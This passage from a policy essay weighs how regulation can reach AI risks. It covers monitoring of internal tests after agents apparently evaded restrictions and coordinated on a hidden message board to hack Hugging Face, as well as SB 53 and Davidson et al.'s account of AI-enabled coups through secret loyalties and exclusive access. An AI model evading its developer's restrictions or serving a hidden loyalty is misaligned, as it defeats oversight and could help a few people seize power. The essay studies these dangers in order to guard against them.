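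OpenAI has since adopted several such precautions. It now monitors all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools, and after the most severe alerts staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A legislature could require rivals that have not had a public embarrassment to take these precautions too. It should probably leave the technical details to an agency, because OpenAI warns that the next incident may look different.

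Regulators could also learn more from each failure. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log cases in which agents misbehave and to let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the investigation. At present the developer decides whether outside researchers get access and for how long, whereas air crash investigators do not need the airline's permission.

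In August, with the legislative session almost over, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, which it had not supported until the governor signed it. In September three state legislators, including SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, called on AI companies to form a safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). Wiener had told KQED in July that the law was still strong, but by September he thought Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier, stricter bill, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

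Wang and colleagues advise regulating the uses and impacts of AI rather than general-purpose models. They argue that one model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants, each with different risks, so rules aimed at the model tend to rely on measures such as computation, which are weak indicators of harm. Their approach is sensible for contracts and job applicants, but the main model in the Hugging Face incident had no customers, and OpenAI never meant to release it. A rule on uses would not have covered that model unless the legislature counted testing as a use.

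Testing inside developers is rated "fairly high" in the table because the developer is known, inspectors can check its precautions, and leaving would be expensive. The government also has a reason to enforce the rules, since the next victim could be a bank or a ministry. The rating is qualified with "for now" because a government that came to depend on one developer's models for its defence might not want to interrupt their testing.

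### When a small group uses AI to take power

Whether regulation can prevent concentration of power depends on who is gaining the power. A government has a very strong reason to stop a company from overthrowing it, but little reason to stop itself from becoming too powerful.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider how a few people, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at such things as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. The likeliest plotters are the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, and Davidson and colleagues think a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. They identify three sources of danger:

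- *Loyalty to a leader.* The head of an institution replaces its staff with AI systems that obey only him, so there is nobody left to refuse an illegal order.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve its users. The army or the civil service then adopts it without knowing.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people keep the most capable systems to themselves, and can plan, persuade or hack far better than anyone who might oppose them.

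Suppose the chief executive of an AI company is plotting a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. A legislature could turn this advice into law by requiring several people to approve any change to a model's training, making the company keep records of what its executives ask the most capable systems to do, and protecting employees who report a plot. Regulation could help here because the company is easy to identify and would lose a great deal by leaving the jurisdiction, and because officials who would lose their jobs in a coup want the rules to work.

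Regulators would have trouble observing a secret loyalty, because the model might behave perfectly until the person it serves needs it. OpenAI's leaders overlooked a message board in their own systems that hundreds of agents were writing on, so outside auditors should not expect to find one hidden instruction reliably. They would probably do better to check who had access to the training process, because people leave records when they change a model. Even so, a rule against secret loyalties makes a plot harder and riskier, which might deter many plotters.

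Now suppose the plotter is a president who orders the army to replace officers with AI systems that answer to him alone. The company that supplies them may have no secret loyalties to hide and have obeyed every safety rule. The regulator who could object works for the president, who can dismiss her or classify the project. The company rules don't address this, because the company is doing what its government has asked.

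SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". This exclusion might cover many of the steps towards a coup, such as buying AI for the army or giving the president's office sole access to a model, even though the coup itself would be unlawful. Even without this exclusion, a state legislature would have little power over the federal army.

Rules for AI companies could still help a little. A law could require every model sold to a government to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them, and require independent testers to confirm this before delivery. Anyone plotting to use the model illegally would then have to retrain it or force the supplier to do so, and either would alert more people. But a government that holds the model's parameters can retrain it in secret, and one that is the supplier's largest customer can make it very expensive for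 the supplier to refuse.

The measures that fit this case bind the government itself. Davidson and colleagues want principles for official use of advanced AI, more oversight of frontier projects, and several independent suppliers for critical systems. To illustrate the value of several suppliers with invented numbers, suppose any one supplier has a 20 per cent chance of hiding a secret loyalty in its systems. If the army buys everything from one company, there is a 20 per cent chance that a plotter controls it all. If it buys equal shares from five companies, and any plotters are unconnected, the chance that at least one share is compromised rises to 67 per cent, but the chance that all of them are falls to 0.03 per cent. The army would accept a higher chance of partial compromise to make total compromise very unlikely.

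Five suppliers offer much less protection against the president, since he can give all five the same order. Protection would have to come from a legislature that controls the budget, from courts, or from officers who still command human soldiers. They can enforce a rule on the executive only while they have power of their own, which is another reason to pass such rules early.

Some safety rules could also make matters worse. If government evaluators get early access to every frontier model, a company finds it harder to plot against the state, but the state learns first about capabilities that it could use against its opponents. Sharing access with a legislature's own experts and with independent researchers would reduce that danger, but it would also give more people the chance to leak or steal a dangerous model.

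A company can also gain power slowly and lawfully, by selling more than its rivals and spending some of the profits on politics. Its market share and lobbying are fairly easy to see. But the government may again have little reason to enforce the law, since it may depend on the company for taxes and software. Competition law can probably limit this kind of power if governments use it early.

### Near-term problems out of reach, long-run ones within it

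Two rows in the table do not fit the critics' division of the problems by date. If that division were right, the near-term problems would all rank high and the long-run ones low.

Criminals can already misuse open-weight models, for example to commit fraud with cloned voices. This is a near-term problem, since the victims are identifiable and the harm is familiar, but nobody can recall the models or monitor their users. OpenAI expects open-source models to soon match the abilities that its agents used against Hugging Face. Someone could then use a similar group of agents to repeat the attack on purpose, with no monitoring or security staff to stop it. Rules on the models will do little to prevent such misuse, though governments can punish those they catch and help likely victims defend themselves.

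Regulation can reach the tests that large developers run internally. If people permanently lose control of an advanced AI system, the first signs may well appear in these tests, as they did in May 2026, when agents began to get around restrictions that their developer believed were working. Supervising the tests therefore bears directly on one of the most serious long-run problems. It is also fairly practical, because there are few large developers and an inspector can ask to see the sandboxes, the alarms and the names of the people authorized to stop a run.

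The number of parties and the government's own interests predict the verdicts better than the date of the harm does. But the verdicts can change as training becomes cheaper, because more companies will be able to run agents as capable as those of July 2026, and some will be too small to attract an inspector or based in countries that have none. An inspector who visits five developers this year might have to find fifty in a few years.
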